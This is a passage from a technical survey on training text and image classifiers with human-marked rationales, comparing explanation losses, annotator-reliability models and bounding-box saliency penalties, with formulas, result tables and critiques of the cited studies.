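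Selecting the examples that the model got wrong from the full text would make the full text look just as harmful. On those examples, 32% of the total, accuracy would be 0% with the full text and about 41% with the rationale. Both dropping and adding words improved accuracy in the low-sufficiency group, but this means little because accuracy there could only rise, given how the group was selected.

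### Four remedies

A model can use human rationales as its input only if someone supplies them for every new text. Carton, Kanoria and Tan therefore trained a model with two parts. An extractor chooses words, and a predictor then classifies the text from those words. With zᵢ for the human mark on word i, ẑᵢ for the extractor's probability of choosing it, and ℓ for cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss for a text of n words is

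$$L = L_c + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \hat z_i)$$

This treats every word and every rationale as equally important. The four proposed remedies each relax that assumption or reduce the harm from the extractor's mistakes.

The first remedy gives extra weight w to the marked words, so that missing one costs more than choosing an unmarked one:

$$L = L_c + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 + w z_i)\,\ell(z_i, \hat z_i)$$

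An average MultiRC text has 52 marked words and 284 unmarked ones, so an extractor that selected nothing would classify about 85% of the words correctly. With w = 4, each marked word counts five times, which gives the marked words a total weight of 260, close to the 284 for the unmarked words.

The second remedy selects whole sentences. It averages the extractor's raw scores uᵢ over each sentence s and keeps or hides the entire sentence according to the result:

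$$\bar u_s = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i \in s} u_i$$

This prevents the extractor from dropping a "not" from the middle of a useful sentence. It suits MultiRC and FEVER, where the annotators marked whole sentences, but not E-SNLI.

The third, called importance embeddings, leaves every word visible. Normally, the predictor receives a blend of the word's embedding eᵢ and that of the mask symbol:

$$\hat z_i e_i + (1 - \hat z_i)\, e_{\text{mask}}$$

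A word that the extractor rejects completely disappears. The new version keeps the word and adds a learned tag for "important" or "unimportant":

$$e_i + \hat z_i\, e_{\text{important}} + (1 - \hat z_i)\, e_{\text{unimportant}}$$

The predictor has access to the whole text, so it can still use a PIN that the extractor missed. But this also means the extracted words are no longer guaranteed to be the ones it relied on.

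The fourth, selective supervision, ignores a human rationale unless the predictor gets the right label from it:

$$L = L_c + I\,\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \hat z_i)$$

Here I is 1 if the prediction from the human rationale is correct and 0 otherwise.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan tried these remedies in many combinations. The table gives accuracy for plain BERT, the two-part model with the ordinary loss, and the best combination.

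| Dataset | BERT, full text | Ordinary two-part model | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| E-SNLI | 89.7% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

The gains over plain BERT were statistically significant on MultiRC and FEVER but not on E-SNLI. On MultiRC, the best combination closed about half the gap between using the full text and using the human rationales. The ordinary two-part model did worse than plain BERT on two of the three datasets, so the marks helped there only after the researchers changed how they used them.

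The comparison somewhat favours the new methods, because the best combination was chosen from 72 models on MultiRC and FEVER and 36 on E-SNLI. A regression over all the models better indicates what each remedy contributed. The figures below are changes in accuracy in percentage points, and those of 0.5 or less were not significant.

| Remedy | MultiRC | FEVER | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on marked words | +1.7 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
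| Whole sentences | +1.5 | +0.1 | not used |
| Importance embeddings | +1.2 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| Selective supervision | +0.4 | −0.6 | −3.2 |

Giving extra weight to marked words helped most consistently, which supports the idea that omissions are the worse error for this kind of model. But high recall wasn't essential. The best MultiRC model overall found 78.4% of the marked words, while the best one without the extra weight reached 70.8% accuracy despite finding only 47.4% of them.

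High recall can also mean that the extractor isn't filtering the text. The best E-SNLI model without importance embeddings had a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%, roughly what an extractor would get by choosing every word. It was about as accurate as plain BERT, because it was in effect reading the full text.

### Why selective supervision failed

Selective supervision made the extractor worse at reproducing both the useful rationales and the others, although it should have improved on the useful ones. On FEVER, the F1 score for agreement with the human marks fell from 79.0 to 61.2 for the useful rationales and from 72.5 to 57.0 for the rest.

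Carton, Kanoria and Tan suggest that ignoring some rationales left the extractor with too little training data. A shortage of data can't easily explain the size of the drop on FEVER, where BERT failed on only about a tenth of the rationales. On MultiRC it failed on about a quarter, yet F1 for the useful rationales fell by just three points. The FEVER figures also come from two models that may have differed in other settings. The one with selective supervision had higher recall and half the precision, which is the pattern expected from a model with extra weight on marked words.

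A more basic problem is that a wrong prediction is weak evidence of a bad rationale. The predictor may fail because it isn't used to cut-up text or hasn't learned the task yet. It may also guess the right label from a bad rationale, especially when there are only two labels. The filter therefore discards some good rationales and keeps some bad ones.

### Guiding attention with six kinds of rationale

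If sufficiency identified useful rationales, developers could test a set of marks before paying for more. Kamp and colleagues examined this on 14 classification tasks made from six datasets. The tasks included recognising arguments, hate speech and names of people or places. For each task they trained four small language models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) with and without a second loss that pulled the last layer's attention weights towards the marks.

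| Model | Tasks with a higher average F1 | Of these, consistent across runs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 83% |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 43% |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 25% |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0% |

Only about 10 of the 56 combinations therefore showed a consistent gain, and even those are uncertain because each was run only three times. The clearest gain was in BERT's recognition of arguments on topics absent from its training data, where F1 rose by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to its 0.81 on familiar topics. The other three models got slightly worse on the same task.

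Sufficiency did not predict where the gains would occur. BERT tended to gain more on datasets with better sufficiency scores, but with only six datasets, the correlation of −0.49 could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The other models showed little or no relationship. Sufficiency also did not predict how well a model could learn to find the marked words.

Looking at individual examples, Kamp and colleagues mostly found fewer correct predictions where the marked words were enough on their own, the opposite of what they had expected. With BERT on the cross-topic argument task, predictions were correct far more often in the highest-scoring tenth of examples, where the unmarked words added the most confidence, than in the lowest-scoring tenth. The researchers concluded that the score mainly measures the influence of the surrounding words, and proposed renaming it "contextual impact".

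The formula itself produces part of this pattern. A score above 0.5 is possible only if f(x), the probability of the correct label, is above 0.5, so the model must have classified the full text correctly. With two classes, a score below −0.5 is possible only if the model classified the full text wrongly. High scores will therefore tend to go with correct predictions even if the rationales for correct and wrong predictions are equally good.

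### Merging several people's marks

When several people have highlighted a text, the merging rule determines which errors are more common. Suppose a 20-word post contains four relevant words. Three annotators work independently, and each marks a relevant word 70% of the time and an irrelevant one 10% of the time. On average, the three usual rules would give these results:

| Words kept | Relevant words missed | Irrelevant words marked |
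|---|---|---|
| Marked by anyone (union) | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Marked by at least two | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Marked by all three (intersection) | 2.6 | under 0.1 |

Real annotators don't err independently, but the example still shows how sharply the rules differ. Eilertsen and colleagues keep words that at least half of the available annotators chose. With three annotators, this requires two votes. If only two people highlighted a post, one vote is enough, so the rule keeps the union of their highlights. The next section covers statistical models that estimate annotators' error rates.

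Kamp and colleagues compared the union and intersection on HateXplain, reporting each result as the ratio of F1 with the marks to F1 without them. Multiplying each ratio by the model's F1 without marks gives the approximate F1 with them.

| Model | Ratio, union | Ratio, intersection | F1, union | F1, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pythia | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
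| ModernBERT | 1.22 | 1.14 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Judged by the ratios, the union did better for three models and tied for the fourth. Kamp and colleagues conclude that including disputed words helps, at least for hate speech. The F1 scores don't support this, because the union was no better for BERT and GPT-Neo and slightly worse for the other two. Its ratios were higher because the models trained without marks, which it was compared with, had lower scores. ModernBERT without marks, for example, had an F1 of 0.499 in the union comparison and 0.547 in the other. Since neither score involved the marks, the difference probably reflects variation between training runs.

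### Why the worse error depends on the method

The corruption tests on MultiRC suggest that it is better to mark too much than too little. For Base Loss on ACE-2005, however, Huang and colleagues found that false marks did more harm than missing ones.

The difference arises because only one of the methods removes the unmarked words. When the rationale replaces the text, the model can't recover a word that was wrongly left out, but it can learn to disregard an unnecessary one, which was in the full text anyway. Under an explanation loss, the model always receives the whole text, so it can still use a word that wrongly went unmarked. But a false mark trains the model to be sensitive to a word that doesn't help, and Base Loss pushes it to be as sensitive to that word as to any other marked word.

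A short calculation shows how the balance depends on the number of marks. Suppose a sentence has k correct marks and the model has learned to divide all its salience equally among them, so Base Loss is zero. Deleting one mark raises the target for the others from 1/k to 1/(k − 1). Adding a false mark lowers their target to 1/(k + 1) and sets the same target for a word with no salience. The loss becomes

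$$L_{\text{delete}} = \frac{1}{k^2(k-1)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad L_{\text{add}} = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$$

| Correct marks | Loss after deleting one | Loss after adding one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.033 |

When a sentence has two marks, the deletion creates more pressure to change the model than the false mark does. With three or more marks, the false mark creates more pressure, and with five it creates more than three times as much. This is consistent with the result on ACE-2005, which averages nearly five marks per sentence.

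Equal shares can't be the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues saw the same pattern with a loss that doesn't require equal shares. Their model, too, had access to the full text throughout training.

A developer whose model classifies from the marked words alone should therefore keep doubtful words in the list. Leaving them out is safer with Base Loss and several marks per sentence.

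## Modelling the mistakes of the annotator or the rule

Order Loss and Gate Loss limit how hard training pushes a classifier towards the marks, whoever made them. Developers can instead treat the marks as noisy evidence and learn how their source behaves. For example, if an annotator tends to highlight whole phrases, a highlight on "the" is little evidence that the word matters.

### One model for the labels and another for the marks

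Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, trained two models together on highlighted film reviews. A classifier with weights θ predicts the label y from the review x. A marking model with parameters φ predicts the highlights r from the review, its label and the classifier's weights. Training looks for the θ and φ that maximise

$$\prod_{i} p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\; p_\phi(r_i \mid x_i, y_i, \theta)\;\cdot\; p_{\text{prior}}(\theta, \phi)$$

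The first factor is the ordinary objective for training a classifier, and the prior discourages extreme weights. The middle factor is high when the classifier's weights make the annotator's highlights likely. Training can therefore favour weights that fit the labels slightly worse but explain the highlights much better. Only the classifier is needed after training.

The classifier gives each of 17,744 words a weight, which is positive if the word suggests a good review. The marking model predicts whether each word falls inside a highlight. It uses the word's weight and the annotator's general habits, such as how long the highlights are and whether they tend to end at a comma. In the fitted model, the odds that a word in a positive review was highlighted were about seven times higher with a weight of 0.13 than with a weight of zero.

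This design allows for both kinds of error. The marking model can attribute a highlight on "the" to the habit of marking whole phrases, so the classifier doesn't need to give "the" a large weight. If an annotator highlights few words, many useful words will go unmarked under the model, so a single missing highlight is only weak evidence that a word isn't useful.

Zaidan and Eisner deliberately prevented the marking model from learning that an annotator often highlights a particular word, such as "great". Learning this would have improved the model's predictions, but the model could then have accounted for the highlights without any change to the classifier.

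Zaidan and Eisner still had to choose how much weight to give the marks. A set of 100 reviews has 100 labels but about 74,000 words, each inside or outside a highlight. With equal weighting, the marks dominated and classification noticeably worsened, so they multiplied the marking term by between 1/300 and 1/50. This factor has the same role as λ in an explanation loss.

The table shows accuracy after training on 100 reviews from each of four annotators. The last column gives the average accuracy with a marking model fitted to one of the other three annotators.

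| Annotator | Labels only | With own marking model | With another person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 71% | 76% | 73.3% |
| A3 | 73% | 76% | 73.3% |
| A4 | 71% | 77% | 74.0% |
| A5 | 70% | 74% | 72.3% |

The average gain was 4.5 points with the annotator's own marking model and 2 points with someone else's. Fitting the model to the individual therefore seems to help, although the difference is only five of the 200 test reviews.

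The highlights improved accuracy at every training set size, up to 1,600 reviews. The method also beat the earlier method of deleting highlighted phrases, though the difference was not significant at every size. A crude description of the annotator was enough, as six of the marking model's 115 parameters provided almost all the benefit.

### Reliability scores for crowd workers

Crowd workers often mark too few texts each to reveal detailed habits. Arous, Dolamic and colleagues (2021), in *MARTA*, give each worker j a single reliability score rⱼ between 0 and 1. Their rationales are whole sentences. If αₛ is 1 when sentence s really supports the label, and Bₛⱼ is 1 when the worker selected it, then

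$$p(B_{sj} \mid \alpha_s, r_j) = \begin{cases} r_j & \text{if } B_{sj} = \alpha_s \\ 1 - r_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The same score applies to the worker's class labels, so someone who often mislabels documents also has less influence over which sentences count as evidence.

Nobody knows the true αₛ, so the program alternates between two steps. First, it combines the classifier's current estimates with the workers' answers and uses the result to update each worker's score. Then it retrains the classifier on the combined estimates. Suppose the classifier gives a sentence a 20% chance of being real evidence. If a worker with a reliability of 0.9 selects it, the chance rises to 69%. If the worker's reliability is 0.6, the chance rises only to 27%.

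A single score can't distinguish missed evidence from false marks. Arous and colleagues report that workers tended to select just one sentence, even when several were relevant. The formula treats each omission as an error, so a careful worker who selects few sentences can look unreliable.

They tested MARTA on two tasks:

| | Wiki-Tech | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the article describe a technology companies commonly use? | Is the review about a book? |
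| Documents | 1,413 | 400 |
| Workers | 58 | 449 |
| Judgements per worker | 77 | 15 |
| MARTA, F1 | 0.680 | 0.960 |
| Best competing method, F1 | 0.618 | 0.952 |

The lead on Amazon is tiny, and with only 100 reviews in the test set it could easily be due to chance. On Wiki-Tech, F1 rose by 6.2 points, but accuracy rose only from 0.882 to 0.886.

MARTA's reported accuracy gain over its own classifier trained without the workers' input was much larger, at 23% on Wiki-Tech and 12.5% on Amazon. Arous and colleagues credit the reliability weighting, but that classifier lacks both the rationales and the weighting, so the comparison can't show which one helped. Testing a version that weighted every worker equally would have separated the two effects.

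MARTA also needed some correct labels. It did better than the classifier alone only when experts had labelled at least 30% of the documents on Wiki-Tech, or at least 10% on Amazon. Arous and colleagues suggest that on a difficult task, a few correct labels aren't enough to identify the reliable workers.

*REALM* (2026) applies the same idea to fine-tuning language models, but for class labels instead of rationales. It learns each annotator's reliability during training, without a clean reference set, and did better than merging the annotators' labels beforehand. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) also models individual annotators, but to preserve their differences instead of correcting them. It trains a language model to write the explanation each annotator would give.

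### Guarantees for vague or partial marks

Theorists call such marks feature feedback, and have worked out how much they can help under stated assumptions. Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with Feature Feedback*, start from the problem that a mark can be vague. "Filibuster" is a good sign that an article is about politics, but few articles contain it. An annotator who marks it may be pointing to a whole topic.

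Their method first groups words into topics, then counts each mark as a vote linking a topic to the document's label. It assigns a label to a topic once the topic has at least n₀ votes and that label's share of them is at least q. With T topics and K labels, their proof shows that every such assignment is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$n_0 \ge \frac{6}{q}\ln\frac{TK}{\delta}$$

The main assumption is that the marks are not systematically misleading. When the marks select a topic, each wrong label may occur at most q/2 of the time, while the right label of a useful topic must occur at least 2q of the time.

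The guarantee is very conservative. With q = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it would require about 680 votes per topic for a collection of newsgroup posts with 200 topics and 20 labels, whereas Poulis and Dasgupta used a minimum of two in their experiments.

They also propose a method for linear classifiers, which add up one weight per word. Such classifiers usually have a penalty on large weights to prevent over-fitting. Poulis and Dasgupta make this penalty c times weaker for marked words. The bound on R_n, the measure of flexibility in Pukdee and colleagues' analysis, becomes

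$$R_n \le \|w^*\|_2\, \max_x \sqrt{\frac{\|x_o\|_2^2}{c} + \|x_R\|_2^2}\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here w* is the classifier they hope to find, x_R contains the words in a document that w* uses, x_o contains the rest, and n is the number of labelled documents. A smaller bound means less risk of fitting chance patterns.

The formula assumes that the marks cover exactly the words w* uses, but the same derivation can show what happens when they don't. The table uses c = 20 and assumes the useful words make up 5% of each document's squared length.

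| Marks | Bound, relative to no marks | Equivalent increase in labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| All useful words and no others | 0.31 | 10 times |
| All useful words and as much again of useless ones | 0.38 | 7 times |
| Half of the useful words | 0.88 | 1.3 times |

Omissions therefore worsen the bound far more than false marks do in this example. ("Half" means half of the squared length and half of the squared weights.) Even so, the bound is no worse than it would be without marks, because the classifier can still use an unmarked word at the ordinary penalty.

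In experiments on six text collections, both methods helped most when labels were scarce. The marks came from word lists made with a trained classifier. Longer lists, which included words that indicated the right label only half the time, sped up early learning but did some harm once labelled documents were plentiful.

These lists had one important advantage over Huang and colleagues' sentiment lexicon. Each class had its own list, and the simulated annotator used only the list for the document's correct label, so it would not mark "Painful" in a positive review.

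### The cost of each annotator error

In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) study a more interactive kind of marking. The learner predicts a label for each new example and points to an earlier example with that label. If the prediction is wrong, the annotator supplies the correct label and a feature that separates the two examples, such as the stripes that distinguish a zebra from a horse.

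The analysis assumes that the examples fall into m groups, each with one label, and that any two groups with different labels can be told apart by a single feature. With a perfect annotator, the learner makes at most about m² mistakes, however many features there are.

Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, allow the annotator to be wrong on up to E examples. At most S of these errors may suggest the same wrong feature for the same group. Their algorithm waits for S + 1 examples to point to a feature before using it, and deletes rules that become too long or attract too much conflicting feedback. The number of mistakes is at most

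$$(m+E)\big((S+1)(m-1)+E+2\big)$$

*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) lowered the limit to m(m − 1) + mE, so each annotator error adds at most m mistakes. The table compares the two limits for ten groups.

| Annotator errors (E) | Similar errors (S) | Limit from 2020 | Limit from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 110 | 90 |
| 10 | 1 | 600 | 190 |
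| 10 | 10 | 2,220 | 190 |

Ten similar errors raise the older limit far more than ten varied ones. Similarity doesn't raise the newer limit, but every repetition still counts as an error. If a rule errs on 2% of examples, E keeps growing with the data, and the limit on the learner's mistake rate approaches 20%. Sabato proves that another algorithm can bring the rate down to about 2% when examples arrive at random, but it isn't computationally efficient.

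Without the assumption about groups, errors can be much more damaging. In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) consider any problem that a learner can solve with at most d mistakes when the annotator is perfect. If the annotator makes E errors, their algorithm makes at most (E + 1)d + E mistakes. It restarts whenever it has made more than d mistakes since it last started.

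They also prove that no algorithm can do much better on every such problem. In the worst case, a single error can therefore lead to nearly as many mistakes as learning the task from scratch. These limits apply to learners that receive a correction after each mistake, and do not predict how a neural network trained with an explanation loss will behave.

### Why a single word list is hard to correct

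Modelling a source's errors works best when the source makes many separate decisions. Suppose an annotator marks a useful word 70% of the time and a useless one 10% of the time, deciding independently at each occurrence. Each unmarked occurrence then divides the odds that the word is useful by three, so ten unmarked occurrences divide them by 59,049.

Now suppose a word list contains 70% of useful words and 10% of useless ones. If the list omits "but", that one omission leaves the word unmarked in every sentence. The odds that "but" is useful therefore fall by a factor of three, whether it occurs ten times or ten thousand. A model that treats each unmarked occurrence as independent evidence will end up assigning almost no probability to "but" being useful.

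Zaidan and Eisner's marking model would have this problem, because it scores every word in every review separately. Letting it learn the list word by word wouldn't help, because it could then predict the marks perfectly without using the classifier's weights, and the classifier would learn nothing from them.

Reliability scores don't solve the problem either. MARTA estimates workers' reliability partly by comparing them with one another, but a single list can be compared only with the classifier, which is trained on that list. A second list helps only if it has different errors, and two sentiment lists would probably both omit "but". The class labels provide independent evidence, but if a dataset has enough of them to correct the list, the list may add little.

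More data can reinforce a repeated error. Poulis and Dasgupta's guarantee requires misleading marks to be rare for each topic, but a word list that wrongly marks "fired" in one sentence about pottery will mark it in all of them.

People can make patterned errors too. When five annotators marked words in newsgroup posts, some confused posts about items for sale with posts about cars or computer graphics. The words they chose for the sale category were worse predictors than the words they left out. Poulis and Dasgupta expected a larger group of annotators to reduce this effect, which is reasonable if different people are confused about different things.

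With a single list, developers need someone to check a sample. Checking 100 randomly chosen marks would give the overall share of false marks to within about nine percentage points, which is enough to decide how much to trust the list but not to estimate separate error rates for "Painful" and "riveting". Correcting individual words requires several checked occurrences of each, so it makes sense to start with the most common ones. The checker has to read whole sentences to find omissions, because checking only the marked words would never reveal that "but" is missing.

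## Bounding boxes and other inexact labels on images

The mistakes in marks on images vary with the shape of each object and how carefully someone drew around it, unlike those in a word list, which are the same in every sentence. A radiologist who draws a box around a lesion also encloses healthy tissue, because lesions aren't rectangular. An explanation loss that treats the whole box as evidence therefore has the fault of indiscrimination. Scribbles and hand-drawn outlines often suffer from insufficiency, because people stop marking once they have shown enough to justify the label. In one photograph of a natural scene, an annotator circled several wildflowers but cut off part of their edges and missed one flower.

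Grad-CAM, the usual attribution method for these images, takes the coarse grids of visual features in one of a network's later layers and weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to its cells. It then sums the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero, which gives a heatmap of the areas that raise the class score.

### Ignoring what nobody marked

The wildflower photograph comes from Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *RES*, who designed an explanation loss for marks with inaccurate edges and missing regions. Their annotators can mark areas as relevant or irrelevant and leave the rest blank. Let zᵢ be 1 for a pixel marked relevant, −1 for one marked irrelevant and 0 for a blank one, and let sᵢ be its value in the heatmap. In slightly simplified notation, the loss is

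$$L_{\text{RES}} = \max\!\big(0,\; \lVert \hat{s} - z \rVert_{\Omega} - \alpha\big) + d_{\Omega}\big(s,\, h(z)\big)$$

The symbol Ω means that both distances cover only the marked pixels. The network can therefore rely on the missed flower without any penalty.

The first term turns the heatmap into yes-or-no values, like the human marks. It sets ŝᵢ to 1 where the heatmap reaches a threshold and to −1 elsewhere. The program picks the threshold that makes these values agree with as many marks as possible. The tolerance α allows a small amount of disagreement before the penalty starts.

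The second term compares the original heatmap with h(z), a smoothed copy of the marks whose values change gradually near the edges. One version of RES uses a fixed blur, and the other learns the smoothing during training. Gao and colleagues call this step imputation, which means filling in missing values, but in the printed formula the smoothed values count only at pixels that someone marked. Smoothing therefore lowers the target just inside an outline, which helps if the annotator drew it too wide, but sets no target just outside it. RES also ignores a flower that the annotator missed.

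RES ignores blank areas, so if nobody marks the grass around the flowers as irrelevant, it does not stop the network from using the grass as a shortcut. Rao and colleagues point out the same weakness in another loss that covers only the marked area.

Gao and colleagues tested RES on two tasks, telling men from women in photographs and natural scenes from urban ones. Each task had 100 training images and 750 test images. They compared RES with two earlier methods, GRADIA and HAICS, which match the heatmap directly to the human marks. In the table, overlap is the area shared by the heatmap and the marks, as a percentage of the total area they cover together.

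| Training | Men/women, accuracy | Men/women, overlap | Scenes, accuracy | Scenes, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 68.4% | 13.7% | 93.4% | 38.6% |
| GRADIA | 70.0% | 16.7% | 95.0% | 39.6% |
| HAICS | 69.3% | 17.6% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| RES, fixed blur | 71.3% | 23.0% | 95.9% | 46.0% |
| RES, learned smoothing | 70.4% | 23.6% | 95.5% | 44.6% |

RES improved the overlap far more than the accuracy. Its best lead in accuracy over GRADIA was 1.3 percentage points on the first task, or about ten of the 750 photographs. The learned smoothing was less accurate than the simple blur on both tasks.

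RES's advantage was clearer with very few images. With 10 or 20 training photographs, GRADIA and HAICS made the classifier less accurate than one trained without marks, while RES still improved it. Gao and colleagues suggest that the older methods over-fitted to errors in the marks. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the tolerance, the smoothing and the blank areas. The tolerance may matter least, since RES outperformed the network trained without marks at every tolerance they tried from 0 to 0.3.

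The overlap scores can also be misleading, because people marked the test images too and may have missed things. A network that correctly highlighted a flower they missed would get a lower score.

### Several annotators and partly marked scans

When several people mark an image, one person's marks may cover what another missed. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *MAGI*, use this for medical images, where some annotators draw much larger regions than others. Many images lack marks from some annotators, and privacy rules can hide who drew what. MAGI trains a second network to generate the marks each annotator would have drawn. It infers who drew each real mark by pairing it with the most similar generated one, and gives each annotator a learned weight in the explanation loss.

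This resembles the reliability scores for crowd workers and has the same limit. The generating network learns from the annotators' merged marks, so if they all miss a lesion, the marks it generates for them will probably omit it too.

Radiologists usually outline a lesion on only a few slices of a three-dimensional scan, because outlining every slice would take too long. *DUE* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) fills in the slices between with a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. It generates each missing slice several times, measures how much the results vary at each point, and gives less weight in the explanation loss to points that vary more. This makes sense for the uncertain edge of a lesion halfway between two outlined slices, but a mistake that the model makes every time still gets full weight, because the results don't vary there.

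### Penalising only what falls outside the box

A box needs a different treatment from a scribble, because its main fault is that it covers too much. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, ask only that the network's strongest evidence lie inside the box, and leave its distribution there free. They first rescale each heatmap so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. They keep the values of at least 0.5 and calculate the penalty as

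$$\ell = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{box},\; s_i \ge 0.5} s_i}{\sum_{s_i \ge 0.5} s_i}$$

This is 1 minus the share of strong saliency that falls inside the box. The grid below shows a small made-up heatmap, with the cells inside the box in bold.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | **1.0** | **0.3** | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | **0.6** | **0.2** | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

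Three cells reach 0.5. Two of them, with values of 1.0 and 0.6, are inside the box, and one, with a value of 0.8, is outside. The penalty is 1 − 1.6/2.4, or about 0.33.

Suppose the lesion fills only column B of the box and the tissue in column C is healthy. A loss that matched the heatmap to the box would keep raising the values in C2 and C3 towards 1. The one-sided penalty doesn't affect them, because both are below 0.5. If D3 fell below 0.5, the penalty would be zero even though half the box had little saliency. Order Loss similarly lets marked words differ from one another.

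The freedom is incomplete while strong evidence remains outside the box. Ignoring the rescaling, the derivative of the penalty is +0.28 for D3 and −0.14 for both B2 and B3. Training therefore lowers D3, which is outside the box, and raises B2 and B3, the two strong cells inside it. It raises those two equally and does not favour an even spread.

Without the cut-off at 0.5, the penalty would equal Rao and colleagues' Energy loss plus 1, and adding a constant doesn't change training. The cut-off makes the penalty more lenient, because an area outside the box can have almost half the peak value without adding to the penalty.

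Faruqui and Dubey also adapted the penalty to images with several labels. A chest X-ray may show both an enlarged aorta and scarred lungs, each with its own boxes. If the loss pooled all the boxes, a network could base its diagnosis of scarring on the aorta without penalty. They therefore made a separate heatmap for each abnormality present and compared it only with the boxes for that abnormality. Rao and colleagues had also used separate boxes for each class, but to save time they trained on one randomly chosen class per image.

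Common abnormalities could still dominate the loss. Faruqui and Dubey prevent this by averaging the penalties within each abnormality first and then across abnormalities. In a batch with nine boxed cases of an enlarged aorta and one of scarring, each condition would contribute half the explanation loss. With a simple average over the cases, the enlarged aorta would contribute 90% of it.

### Results on chest X-rays

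Faruqui and Dubey tested the method on VinDr-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. They used 12,000 images for training and 1,500 each for validation and testing. They trained each of four networks without the penalty and with ten values of λ from 0.1 to 1.

The table gives the average share of all saliency, strong and weak, that fell inside the correct boxes. It also gives the F1 score for classification, pooled over the 14 abnormalities.

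| Network | In boxes, λ = 0 | In boxes, λ = 0.1 | In boxes, λ = 1 | F1, λ = 0 | F1, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

Even the weakest guidance moved much of the saliency into the boxes. For EfficientNet-B1, λ = 0.1 produced about 85% of the improvement seen at λ = 1. ViT-B/32, however, did worse on this measure at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.1.

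Classification F1 rose for three networks and fell for one, by at most 0.037. Faruqui and Dubey ran each setting once, and F1 varied by about 0.02 to 0.04 among the guided runs of a single network, so most of these changes could be chance. The gain in the saliency score is much too large to be chance. However, the penalty trains the same Grad-CAM heatmaps that the score measures, so the gain doesn't show whether the networks now diagnose from different evidence.

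The penalty helped least when a box was much smaller than one cell of the Grad-CAM grid. A heatmap that coarse can't highlight a tiny lesion without also highlighting the area outside its box, so the score can be near zero even when the highlighted cell is close to the right place.

### Lesions outside the boxes, and lesions the network skips

The one-sided penalty corrects for boxes that are too large but not for boxes that are missing. Suppose cell D3 in the grid contains a second lesion that no radiologist boxed. The penalty is still 0.33, and training still lowers the saliency of D3, just as it would for a hospital's label in the corner of the image. The cut-off limits this effect, because the penalty stops once D3's saliency drops below 0.5, but the network is still penalised if it treats the second lesion as equally strong evidence.

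Developers can reduce this problem by merging marks from several people. Faruqui and Dubey combine all the radiologists' boxes for an abnormality, so an area counts as marked if anyone boxed it. That suits a one-sided penalty, which does little harm when the marked area is too large. Merging wouldn't help with a lesion that every radiologist missed. RES wouldn't penalize a model for using such a lesion, but it also wouldn't discourage shortcuts in unmarked areas.

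Leaving the distribution free also allows the network to skip marked lesions. If an X-ray has two boxes for the same abnormality, the penalty is zero when all the strong saliency falls inside one of them. An earlier study by Faruqui and Dubey, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), shows signs of this. They trained 224 classifiers, each for one of seven conditions, with several forms of the loss and values of λ from 0.25 to 1. As λ rose, a larger share of the total saliency fell inside the boxes, but the heatmaps reached fewer boxes.

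Median accuracy stayed about the same, but the mean fell slightly and the results varied more. Strong guidance therefore seems to have hurt a minority of the classifiers.

That study used a looser cut-off, which kept the top half of the pixels in every heatmap, however low their values. A box that covers 10% of an image can contain at most a fifth of those pixels, so the penalty could never fall below 0.8, even for a perfect heatmap. The later method avoids this by selecting pixels by value instead of keeping a fixed number.

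### Outlines and automatic masks

With an accurate outline of the object, there is less reason to leave the marked area free. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, use outlines from existing datasets and minimise

$$L_{\text{CAMAL}} = \bar{s}_{\text{outside}} - \bar{s}_{\text{inside}}$$

where each term is the average heatmap value in that area. In the grid above, the averages are 0.16 outside and 0.53 inside, so the loss is −0.37. Raising any cell inside lowers the loss by the same amount, including the healthy tissue in column C. That is reasonable for an exact outline but would be a mistake for a loose box.

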